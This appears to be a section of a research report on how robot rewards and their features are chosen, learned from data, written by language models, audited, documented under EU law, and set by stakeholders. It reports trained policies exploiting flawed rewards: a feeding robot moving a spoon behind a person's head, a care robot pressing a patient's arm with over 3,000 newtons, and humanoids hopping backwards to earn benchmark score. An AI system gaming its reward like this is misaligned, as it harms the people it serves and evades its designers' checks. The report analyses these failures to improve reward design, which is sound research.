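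Even when the right feature exists, it reflects the person who taught it. If the owner ends each trace 30 centimetres from their own body, the robot also stays 30 centimetres from a visitor who would prefer 60. Some of those at risk can't teach the robot at all. The cat in the knife experiment could not push the arm or answer questions, so its protection depended on the researchers including distance to the cat in the list of features.

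## Do learned or machine-written rewards remove the designer's choices?

The cat would not have depended on anyone's list of features if the robot had learned its whole reward from video, or if a language model had written it from a description of the kitchen. Engineers now use both approaches. But someone still selects the videos, writes the description and decides when the reward is good enough.

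### How engineers specify rewards in 2026

Engineers who train walking robots still write many rewards by hand. In *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a controller for a humanoid's legs is trained on a reward with four terms. It gains reward for matching the commanded speed (weight 1.2) and turning rate (1.1), and loses reward for using motor torque and for rocking its body. No term penalizes hitting a person, so a robot commanded to walk into someone loses reward only to the extent that the collision disturbs its motion.

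Some of these rewards also specify how the robot should walk. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trains a four-legged robot with a reward that weights a particular gait twice as heavily as matching the commanded speed. *FORGE* (2026) rewards a humanoid for putting its feet down at the right times and moving its hands along set paths. By Knox and colleagues' standard, these terms are reward shaping because they reward a way of walking that the designer expects to work.

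Examples of good movement can replace some of these descriptions. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) mainly rewards a humanoid for matching reference motions and adds a few hand-set penalties, such as 10 points for each joint outside its range. *T-GMP* (2026) trains a second network to distinguish the robot's movements from an expert's and uses its output as a "style" reward. The researchers report that with this reward, the weights on the other terms matter much less, so they can keep the same terms for different tasks. They still choose which expert the robot should resemble.

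Robots that handle objects face more varied tasks, and researchers increasingly train general models to judge a robot's progress from camera images. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their July survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a reward for final success doesn't show whether a particular step helped or undid earlier work, whereas a progress model can score an attempt as it happens. Some of these models learn from labelled videos, and others from comparisons between attempts.

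Behavioural cloning, which copies people's actions, needs no explicit reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a robot trained this way may act irrationally where demonstrations are missing or poor. Designers don't set a weight for safety, but they still choose whose behaviour to record and which measurements the policy receives, and a badly chosen measurement can lead to causal confusion.

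### What counts as progress in a video

A reward model that learns from images isn't limited to features that someone thought to name. People can mark down an unstable grasp or an unacceptable contact without writing a formula for it, and a network can learn from their scores. But scoring every moment of a video is expensive. Zhang and colleagues report that the most common automatic method relies on time, assuming that later frames of a successful demonstration are closer to completion. If a recording has T frames, frame t gets the label

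progress = t / T

A 200-frame recording might show an arm putting away dishes and waiting from frame 80 to frame 120 while a child walks past. During the wait, the label would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 although no dish had moved. If the arm had instead brushed past the child without stopping, the labels would still have risen steadily to 1. They depend only on each frame's position in the recording, so they contain no information about the child.

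According to *Yuheng* (2026), time-based labels also make reward models score attempts that stall or go backwards too highly. Engineers counter this by creating artificial failures. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes ReWiND, which rewinds recordings, and VLAC, whose training data include mismatched examples. These examples teach a model to recognise unfinished or irrelevant attempts. They don't show a robot that finished its task but frightened someone along the way, so an engineer would have to collect or label such cases on purpose.

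### Accurate predictions, failed tasks

Even a network that receives all the right measurements can learn the wrong reward from them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each task, they used the true reward to judge 52,326 pairs of attempts and trained a neural network to learn a reward from these judgements. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

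| Task | Correct predictions for new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each learned reward scored the worse policy higher than the better one. The training algorithm had therefore found behaviour that the reward scored higher, and the fault was in the reward.

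In the feeding task, the reward should have depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most of the training data, the spoon approached from in front. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, measured forward from the mouth. In front of the face, a reward of −x equals the correct reward of −|x|. At 10 centimetres behind the mouth, −|x| is −10 but −x is +10. The network had learned something close to −x, so the robot could earn more by moving the spoon behind the person's head than by feeding them.

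In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Performance improved greatly when the researchers removed measurements that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the true reward depended on the misleading measurement.

When Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the network, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the measurement was necessary for learning the right reward but not for doing the task.

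The scratching task failed even with more data, larger networks, perfectly consistent judgements and no irrelevant measurements. Performance rose sharply only after the researchers added a hand-written feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched properly. The network already had the measurements needed to compute this feature, but had not learned to combine them.

These networks were small and learned from lists of measurements, so their success rates are a poor guide to today's large video models. But learned rewards still led robots to the wrong objects in *CriticHack* in 2026. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the robot for straying from situations in the training data, but this made performance worse. They recommended more varied training data, which newer systems partly provide by including artificial failures.

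### Language models that propose features

Another way to find a missing feature is to ask a language model what it might be. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, developed a method called ALGAE that does this with only a few demonstrations. It starts with one feature, distance to the goal, and repeats these steps:

1. Fit the weights of the current features to the demonstrations, using maximum entropy IRL.
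2. Plan the best motion under those weights.
3. Compare this motion with a demonstration, and stop if they are close enough.
4. Otherwise, show both motions to a language model (GPT-4o), describe the task and the scene, and ask which feature explains the difference.
5. Ask the language model for code that computes this feature, and add it to the list.

The language model receives the full record of both motions, so it can distinguish them even when their listed feature totals are the same.

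The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with a different feature missing each time. The table shows the results when the arm had to reach new goals, on a scale from 0 (worst motion) to 1 (best).

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model writes features and weights | Reward learned from all 97 measurements | Random motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
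| Distance to table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Angle of cup | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from all 97 measurements worked about as well as moving at random, which supports the old argument for short feature lists when demonstrations are few. ALGAE clearly did best for the laptop, but for distance to a person it did no better than a language model that wrote the features and weights without seeing any demonstrations. When the researchers moved the person, both methods scored 0.53. Each result averages only three runs, so small differences mean little.

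Peng and colleagues also tried ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to learn how high to hold its hand above a plant pot. ALGAE outperformed the language model alone by more than it had in simulation, because in cluttered rooms the language model added features for irrelevant objects.

The method's weak point is deciding when to stop, because in simulation the program compared motions using the true features, which nobody would have in a kitchen. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person would ideally judge whether the robot was doing the right thing. They also warn that the method works only when the language model's predictions match what the user wants. If someone steers the arm around an empty chair because their dog likes to jump onto it, the language model might attribute the detour to a nearby lamp.

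### Language models that write the whole reward

Eureka, a 2023 system, is an early example of the automated trial and error that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared in October 2026. Its language model reads the simulated environment's source code and a description of the task, then writes several rewards at a time. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task, gives the language model statistics on how each term changed during training, and prompts it for the next batch. In one run on a button-pressing task, the first eight rewards produced success rates from 0% to 89%.

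Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, extend this search to observations. Their system, LIMEN, has a language model write two functions, one that computes what the robot observes and one that computes its reward. LIMEN trains policies on each pair, measures their success rate and prompts the language model to improve the functions based on the results. Each search covers 30 candidates and costs about $3 to $11 in language-model fees.

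The researchers retrained the best design for each task ten times. Success averaged 99%, 99% and 85% on three grid puzzles of increasing difficulty. It averaged 48% for a four-legged robot recovering from pushes and 45% for an arm following a moving target. When LIMEN could change only the reward, success fell to 19% and 1% on the two harder puzzles, where the standard observations didn't describe the objects' relative positions. When it could change only the observations, the arm never succeeded.

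Changing both was therefore the only approach that always avoided near-total failure, though it wasn't always the best. For the arm, changing only the reward gave a 70% success rate. The search is also unreliable on difficult problems. On the hardest puzzle, three of five searches never got above 10%.

For the four-legged robot, the language model wrote a reward with 14 terms. One term penalises tilting once the vertical part of the body's "up" direction drops below 0.65. Nobody on the research team had to choose that threshold. The language model also included the exact force of each push in the observations, and Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on such privileged information.

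### Where the choices go

Someone has to decide which variables a language model can use before it can write a reward. The main variables that Jaswal and colleagues listed for the push-recovery task describe the robot's body, its position and the push. A reward made from these variables cannot penalise the robot for stumbling into a bystander. The Text2Reward method gives the language model a human-written summary of the environment, so whatever the summary leaves out is hard to reward.

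The prompt can contain value judgements too. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, adds an instruction to produce stable, smooth motion. One sentence like this influences every term the language model writes, and its author doesn't have to specify how smooth the motion must be or what to sacrifice for smoothness. The October overview's researchers also found that some task descriptions in their own experiments were inaccurate.

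The measure of success probably matters most, because it determines which rewards the search keeps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests 30 changes to the search procedure, and only four clearly helped, including selecting rewards by task success. Showing the language model the environment's source code had no clear benefit.

Anything the measure leaves out is subject to the kind of competition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. In one simulation, a care robot with a machine-written reward scored well on the benchmark's measure for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. This behaviour scored poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of human preferences.

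On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available benchmark score, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then programmed one humanoid to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place. Both earned comparable scores, so the problem was in the benchmark.

Some systems replace the benchmark score with an AI model that judges images of the robot. The camera's position then becomes one of the designer's choices. In the researchers' own study, an AI judge scored videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until people noticed and made new videos. Even a good view may not show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's skin.

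Training data also reflect choices. A simulator's labels cover only what its variables represent, and labels from another AI model inherit that model's errors. A language model's suggestions depend on its training data, which probably include many warnings about knives near cats but not a particular family's reasons for avoiding a chair.

### What an unrestricted reward still assumes

A designer could go further and let the reward be any function of the situation, the action and its result, but the learner would still need assumptions to infer this reward from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask whether, with unlimited data, a reward learned under wrong assumptions has the same best policies as the true reward, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

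The answer depends on how the learner models people. If it assumes that people always act optimally, any departure from optimal behavior can lead it to learn a reward whose best policies are wrong. A learner that uses the noisy-rationality model still gets the best policies right if people take every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. But it ranks all the other policies correctly only if people follow the model's formula exactly, although their β can differ from the value the model assumes.

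None of the standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policies if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can finish a job quickly, for a reward of 0.5 now, or carefully, for a reward of 1 ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the careful finish is worth only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 now, so the person chooses the quick one. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 values a reward ten steps away at about 90% of its size, so it infers that the quick finish's reward is at least 0.9 times the careful one's, when the true ratio is 0.5. If it plans with this inferred reward and its own γ, it will choose the quick finish. With the person's actual reward and the same γ, it would choose the careful finish, since 0.90 is more than 0.5.

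A wrong model of how actions affect the world causes similar trouble, because the learner can infer at most an action's average reward from behaviour, and that average depends on how likely each result is. Suppose the learner believes a motion has a 50% chance of spilling coffee. A reward of −2 for spilling and 0 for not spilling averages −1, but so does a reward of 0 for spilling and −2 for not spilling, so the learner can't tell them apart. If the real chance of a spill is 10%, the averages are −0.2 and −1.8, and the two rewards can favour very different behaviour.

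These results are strict because they require the best policies to match exactly. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct behaviour, but they leave this for later work. They also note that restricting the possible rewards can sometimes remove the problem. For example, if only one step can earn reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. A designer who replaces a list of features with an unrestricted reward may therefore depend more on the remaining assumptions.

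### Fewer choices, with wider effects

Machine-written rewards have an advantage for people whom designers overlook, because a language model might suggest keeping away from faces to a designer who never thought of it. The choices still left to the designer can also be easier for outsiders to discuss. A patient with no opinion about the weight on joint torque will still have one about whether a robot that hurts people should count as successful.

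A designer's choices can also affect more robots and tasks when many robots use the same learned progress model. A mistake in a hand-written reward usually affects one robot or one task, but a gap in the shared model's training videos can affect every task it scores.

The form of the reward affects how hard such a gap is to find. LIMEN's rewards are ordinary code, so a reader can go through all 14 terms and notice that none of them mentions people. Tien and colleagues could trace some of their networks' mistakes by calculating how the reward responded to each input, because each input was a named measurement, such as the speed of a joint. A video model has no terms to read, and its inputs are pixels, none of which alone represents the distance to a person.

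## How can a choice of features be audited?

An auditor can read every term in a reward's code and still miss serious faults. Designers may have left out something people care about, or merged outcomes that people would rank differently. They may also have given a feature a formula that doesn't measure what its name describes, or let the reward trade one outcome for another at a rate people would reject. An auditor has to search for each of these faults in a different way.

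| Fault | Example | How an auditor can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An arm carries coffee with no feature for distance to people | Have people compare two motions that differ only in that distance |
| Merged categories | One penalty covers hitting a car and hitting a pedestrian | Have people compare two outcomes that earn the same reward |
| Faulty measure | A flipped brick counts as lifted | Calculate the feature for unusual cases |
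| Unacceptable exchange rate | A moment of fast driving makes up for hitting someone | Work out the rate from the weights, formulas and time step |

### What reading and testing miss

A list of weights has no entry for a missing feature. A reader could find the coffee-carrying arm's three weights sensible and not notice that none of them concerns people's faces. Merged categories are just as easy to overlook, because a large collision penalty looks strict whichever collisions it covers. Knox and colleagues' eight sanity checks include one for missing attributes, but it works only if the reader can think of what is missing.

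Testing the machine in the situations it trained in may not reveal a missing feature. If nobody sat near the arm during training, nobody will sit near it in the test. If someone always sat behind the laptop, an arm that avoids the laptop will also avoid them, so it will pass. Engineers may also score the test with the same reward used in training. The arm's score would then stay the same if only its distance to someone's face changed, and the reward for Bora's humanoid would still favour a twisted waist.

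### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces a measure called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A stakeholder, meaning someone with an interest in how the machine behaves, ranks a set of trajectories. A program ranks the same trajectories by their total discounted reward, then compares the two rankings pair by pair:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

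P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the stakeholder. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Statisticians call this measure Kendall's tau-b.

The paper's example uses the driving reward under which a car that crashes on one trip in ten outscores a parked one. This reward ranks a successful trip first, then this risky driving, then staying parked, then crashing. Most people would rank staying parked above the risky driving. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

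The formula gives every pair the same weight, so each reversed pair here lowers the score by 0.33, whether the two drives are nearly equal or one has a 10% risk of a crash. An auditor should therefore check which pairs are reversed as well as the score.

The coefficient provably stays the same if a designer doubles every reward or adds potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation. This is useful because an auditor has no reason to object to either change.

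### Does the score help designers?

The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners on a version of Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water game from Booth and colleagues' study. Participants studied an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions better matched it. Each participant made these choices with three different amounts of information.

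| Information | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 1 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 0.51 |
| Reward functions, coefficient and chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 0.60 |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not, and the times exclude the work of producing the ranking. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while those trained on the better one averaged about 30 to 52. People who saw only the reward functions still chose wrongly about a third of the time, which supports the case against relying only on reading them.

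However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the game's own measure of success, not from a person's judgment. Someone ranking the motions of a kitchen arm would probably be less consistent, and nobody would have a correct answer to check the ranking against.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements and a harder task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated spacecraft landing. Eleven practitioners then tuned the reward's eight weights to match the researcher's preferences. Six saw the coefficient after every change, while the other five saw only the total reward for each clip. Rewards tuned with the coefficient led to landings on the target pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for those tuned without it (p = 0.042).

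This result is fragile. An average of 20% across five people, with a standard error of 20 points, means that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. The coefficient also didn't make the job quick, since people who had it still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

### When no weights can raise the score

A low score can result from bad weights or from a bad list of features. To tell these apart, an auditor can keep the list fixed and search for the weights that give the highest score. If this score is much higher than the current one, the current weights are bad. If even the best weights score well below 1, the list may lack a feature.

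Each preference in the ranking requires the weights to give the preferred motion a higher score. If someone prefers the motion that passes 10 centimetres further from the laptop in one pair, and the motion that passes 10 centimetres closer to it in another, with all other listed features equal, the two differences cancel out and no weights can satisfy both preferences. By a standard theorem, such requirements conflict only when some of the differences in feature totals, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero. A program can find the pairs responsible, and the auditor can replay those recordings to look for what else changed, such as where the person was sitting.

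For large sets of comparisons, Muslimani and colleagues replace the count of pairs with a smooth function, so ordinary training methods can search for good weights. They developed this method to learn rewards, and in their user study they assume the eight features are sufficient, which an audit has to test.

A low score can have causes other than a missing feature. People sometimes contradict themselves, so the auditor should show them the conflicting pairs again. Two people can each be consistent and still disagree, so the auditor should fit weights to each person's ranking before combining them. A feature with the wrong formula can also produce conflicts that no choice of weights can resolve.

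A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. If the weights can take any values, three features can put four motions in any order, unless the motions' feature totals lie in a single plane. An auditor who picks a few ordinary motions may therefore find weights that fit perfectly even though an important feature is missing.

The score also doesn't reflect any harm that is absent from the ranked trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* therefore recommends ranking trajectories that differ widely. In its game, scores based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. But the game has only 16 squares, so a kitchen would probably need many more trajectories.

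### Writing the choices down

To decide which trajectories to show people, an auditor needs to know what the designer considered and what the designer left out. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document for recording this. The six sections of a *Reward Report* cover the system's basic details, aim, relationship to people and institutions, implementation, evaluation and maintenance.

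Several of the questions concern the faults an audit should find. Designers list the measures in the reward and say where they came from. They answer the most direct question about omissions by listing measures that matter for oversight but are not in the reward, and explaining why they left them out. They also explain how they scaled the reward's terms and under what conditions their measurements are valid. They name the people whose interests the system affects, including those whose interests they don't intend to consider. None of the questions specifically covers which outcomes a single term merges.

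Gilbert and colleagues intend designers to keep updating the report after release. Designers state in it when the next review is due and which events should trigger an earlier one, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a demand from a group with the power to require an audit. For a household arm, repeated complaints from visitors could be a trigger. Designers also record each change and the reason for it in a changelog.

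The main weakness is that designers fill in the report themselves. A designer who never thought about faces will not list distance to faces among the omitted measures. The report can still help if someone with different interests reads it.

### What EU law requires

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes certification as the long-term aim of such reports, and suggests first adding them to the technical assessments that state agencies already carry out. The EU's AI Act separately requires documentation for systems it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. Providers must describe their key design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". They must also cover foreseeable unintended outcomes, risks to health and safety, and whether their performance metrics are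 appropriate.

The annex never mentions rewards, but for a learning robot these requirements should cover the reward, its features and its weights. They don't require a list of what the reward ignores. The assumptions must cover the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, which may leave out bystanders. Providers must also explain trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions they adopt to comply with the Act, so they might not have to explain how much speed makes up for a near miss.

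Few robots or vehicles fall directly under this documentation duty. The Act's Annex I divides EU product laws into two sections. The duty applies to high-risk AI in products under Section A, which includes medical devices, so it could cover a surgical robot. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, which includes cars.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery, and with it most robots, from Section A to Section B. The change had long been contentious, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from a German occupational safety body. The European Commission must now add requirements to the EU's machinery rules that reflect the relevant parts of the Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The section they must reflect includes the documentation duty, but the amendment doesn't settle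 how much of Annex IV robot makers will have to follow.

The amendment also postponed the Act's own high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by the transport partnership ERTICO, gives traffic management as an example of a stand-alone system. It also lists vehicle safety components under the August 2028 date, but this overlooks the difference between Sections A and B.

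Models already lawfully on sale by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The documentation is meant for regulators and the bodies that certify products. The Act doesn't require providers to publish it, so someone who works beside a robot may never see what its maker assumed about them.

### Auditing the coffee-carrying arm

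An auditor can start by listing what the features ignore. For the coffee-carrying arm, whose features are efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop, the list includes distance to people, the angle of the cup and the noise of the motors. The auditor can also check whether a feature treats different situations as the same. The laptop feature treats passing above the laptop like passing beside it, although only a cup above the keyboard can drip onto it.

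The owner, visitors and a language model can suggest additions to the list. Additions can also come from records of pushes that produced low situational confidence. Benac and colleagues' method can show whether demonstrators relied on something the robot did not record. But none of these will reveal a harm that nobody has noticed or imagined.

Next, the auditor builds pairs of motions that differ only in one quantity the features ignore. Suppose a person sits to the right of the laptop, and the arm has to move the cup from directly behind the laptop to directly in front of it. The arm can go around on the left or take the mirror-image path on the right. Both paths have the same speed, height and distance from the laptop, but the right-hand path passes close to the person. The auditor adds two more motions for comparison. The numbers are invented, and higher totals are worse.

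| Motion | Efficiency | Distance to table | Intrusion near laptop | Closeness to person (not in the reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the left | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight over the laptop | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| High detour on the left | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Around the right | 4 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A pair can differ in more ways than the auditor intended. The arm may need to bend its joints differently on the right, which could make it louder or block the person's view. The auditor should therefore build several pairs for each quantity. Some harms, such as a sore shoulder after months of leaning out of the arm's way, won't appear in any short motion.

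The auditor then asks affected people to rank the motions, preferably after watching them from where they normally sit, because a video may not convey how loud or startling an arm is. Suppose one person ranks them in the order of the table, with the right-hand path last. The rankings can't reveal harms that this person doesn't notice, or harms to people the auditor didn't ask. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* also warns that the coefficient can mislead if someone's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

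Finally, the auditor tests whether any weights reproduce the ranking. With every weight set to 1, the cost function gives the four motions values of 10, 14, 15 and 10. The left-hand and right-hand paths tie, and the coefficient is 0.18. Changing the weights hardly helps, because no weights can raise the coefficient above 0.24, which can be reached by giving weight only to the table.

If the auditor adds closeness to the person with a weight of 1 and lowers the laptop's weight to 0.5, the costs become 10, 13.5, 15 and 18. Their order matches the person's ranking exactly, so the coefficient is 1. With enough comparisons to estimate the weights properly, the auditor could also calculate the teaching risk of the original list.

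The result makes it plausible that distance to the person is a missing feature, but doesn't prove it. Another quantity that is high only on the right, such as how much the arm blocks the person's view, would fit the result equally well. More pairs could distinguish between these explanations. The test also can't show whether the trained arm will do what the corrected reward favours, or whether the arm has a sensor that can locate the person.

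The audit's result depends heavily on which motions the auditor chooses. If the auditor had left out the right-hand path, the original reward with equal weights would have reproduced the ranking of the other three. The coefficient would have been a perfect 1, even though that reward had no feature for people.

### Trials outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have tested a complete audit of this kind on a robot in everyday use. Researchers have mostly used the coefficient in games and simulations. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for a racing game and used a version of the coefficient to discard poor ones before training. An AI model supplied the preferences by comparing the trained cars' videos and driving data, so the scores measured agreement with that model rather than with a person.

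*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a simulator's own reward. On a simulated walking task, five learning methods scored between 0.26 and 0.72. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it can't show what the simulator's reward leaves out, because a learned reward with the same omissions could score a perfect 1.

The evidence for documentation is also limited. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommendation system and a traffic-control project. The chatbot's designers helped with the chatbot report. These examples show that people can fill in the form for quite different systems, but Gilbert and colleagues did not measure whether doing so helps designers find omissions.

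Bobu and colleagues deliberately withhold features, which suggests an inexpensive way to test an audit. Researchers could remove a feature from a robot arm's reward without telling the auditors which one, then record how often the auditors find it and how many people they need to ask. The test would still cover only omissions the researchers had thought of.

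## Who should choose the features?

An audit can show that people care about something no feature represents, but someone still has to decide whether it belongs in the reward. Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements, with a reward that counts delivery time, battery use and collisions. The company's engineers, its customers, pedestrians and the authorities that regulate pavements all have some claim to decide what else should count.

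### Engineers, users, bystanders and regulators

Engineers know what a robot's sensors can measure and how a learner might exploit a badly written term. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) argue that AI researchers should help determine an algorithm's weights rather than just enter the ones they are given, because they have useful technical knowledge and a responsibility to understand the consequences.

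Technical knowledge doesn't settle how much room a robot should leave people, though, and engineers may have little else to go on. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) simulated robots moving among pedestrians under a 5 km/h limit. There were no established settings for such robots, so the study drew on earlier research to choose a default way of moving, a more conservative version and a more aggressive one. Comparing versions is sensible in a simulation, but a company that put the aggressive version on the street would also be deciding how often pedestrians have to give way.

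Users know their own preferences better than an engineer does, and Shi and Knox designed their process so that non-experts could write rewards. A passenger is the best judge of how much jolting is acceptable. Users have a weaker claim to choose the features when their choices can harm other people. A customer waiting indoors for a parcel benefits from a faster robot and may never meet it on the pavement. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a program that collects preferences and arguments from a robot's users and selects one preference when they conflict. The program does not include the preferences of passers-by, because they are not users.

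Researchers who study robots in public call bystanders *incidentally co-present persons*, according to *Walking with Robots* (2026). They never agreed to the robot and usually can't correct it, but it can hit them. Protecting them may also require calculating risk from their perspective. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of an automated car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe but feel dangerous to the people in the slower vehicle. The paper proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's perspective, although someone still has to choose the perspective.

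Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) argue in *WeBuildAI* for including everyone affected, because people often know most about their own needs and have better reason to accept rules they helped to write. They cite software for scheduling school start times in Boston, which was meant to reduce racial disparities. The city never adopted it, because its developers had overlooked things that mattered to the community and people objected.

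Regulators can bind every maker. If one company's robots wait for pedestrians and a rival's don't, the first company makes fewer deliveries an hour, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Wallach and Marchant's argument that new institutions are needed to set acceptable levels of performance, but doubt that general standards can reconcile people's needs in particular settings. They also note that the EU's draft AI rules let providers choose the technical means of meeting the requirements. A standard could therefore require a safe distance and leave the maker to define it. The final Act requires some providers to explain such choices in their documentation, but doesn't specify what they must choose.

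### Letting stakeholders build the formula

The best-documented cases of non-engineers shaping features come from systems that allocate food and kidneys, not from robots. These cases are still relevant because both systems score options by features and weights.

Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations that need it. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, volunteers, food donors and recipient organisations.

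Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and a program fitted weights to their answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten chose the fitted model as the better match for their views and five chose their own rule. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

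The researchers then ran the combined model on 1,760 past donations. On an inequality scale where 0 means equal shares and 100 means one organisation gets everything, the staff's choices scored 68 and the model's scored 42. The model also sent more food to poorer areas and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

The researchers, not the participants, chose the final list of features. They kept eight factors that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data, such as travel time, poverty rate and the time since the last donation. This excluded concerns that few people raised or that nobody had recorded data on. A human dispatcher could partly make up for this by choosing from the model's top twelve suggestions. One member of staff said that a computer would never know that people at one place love peaches and make pies with them. A robot meeting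 someone on a pavement has to act too quickly for a person to review its options in this way.

The clients who eat the food had no vote, and staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead. Lee and colleagues explain that the clients had no experience of how the food reached them, and that the charity did not have their contact details for privacy reasons.

### Asking the public which patients should come first

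Freedman and colleagues studied kidney exchange and consulted people with no stake in it. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and it needs a rule for choosing between sets that tie.

The researchers asked 100 online workers to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally should consider and four that it should not. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health behaviour, such as drinking, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. The researchers kept only these three because support then dropped sharply, with 18 mentions in favour and 5 against for the fourth category, having dependents.

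This rule favours features that come to mind easily. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that more people might have supported using criminal records if asked directly, and that their instructions had mentioned age as an example. Ranking features by the ratio of support to opposition would also have produced a different list, with a patient's attitude (6 to 0) first and expected future (8 to 1) tied with age.

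The researchers next gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. Another 289 online workers chose between every pair of the eight resulting patients. The fitted scores ranged from 1 for the young, healthy, light drinker to 0.003 for the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission.

In simulations, breaking ties with these scores left the overall share of matched patients at about 62%, but the algorithm matched the top-scoring kind of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-scoring kind. Replacing the scores with values from 1 to 0.993, in the same order, made almost no difference. So the results depended on the choice of attributes and the order of the patients, and very little on the exact weights. This is partly because the weights only broke ties, unlike the weights in a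 driving reward.

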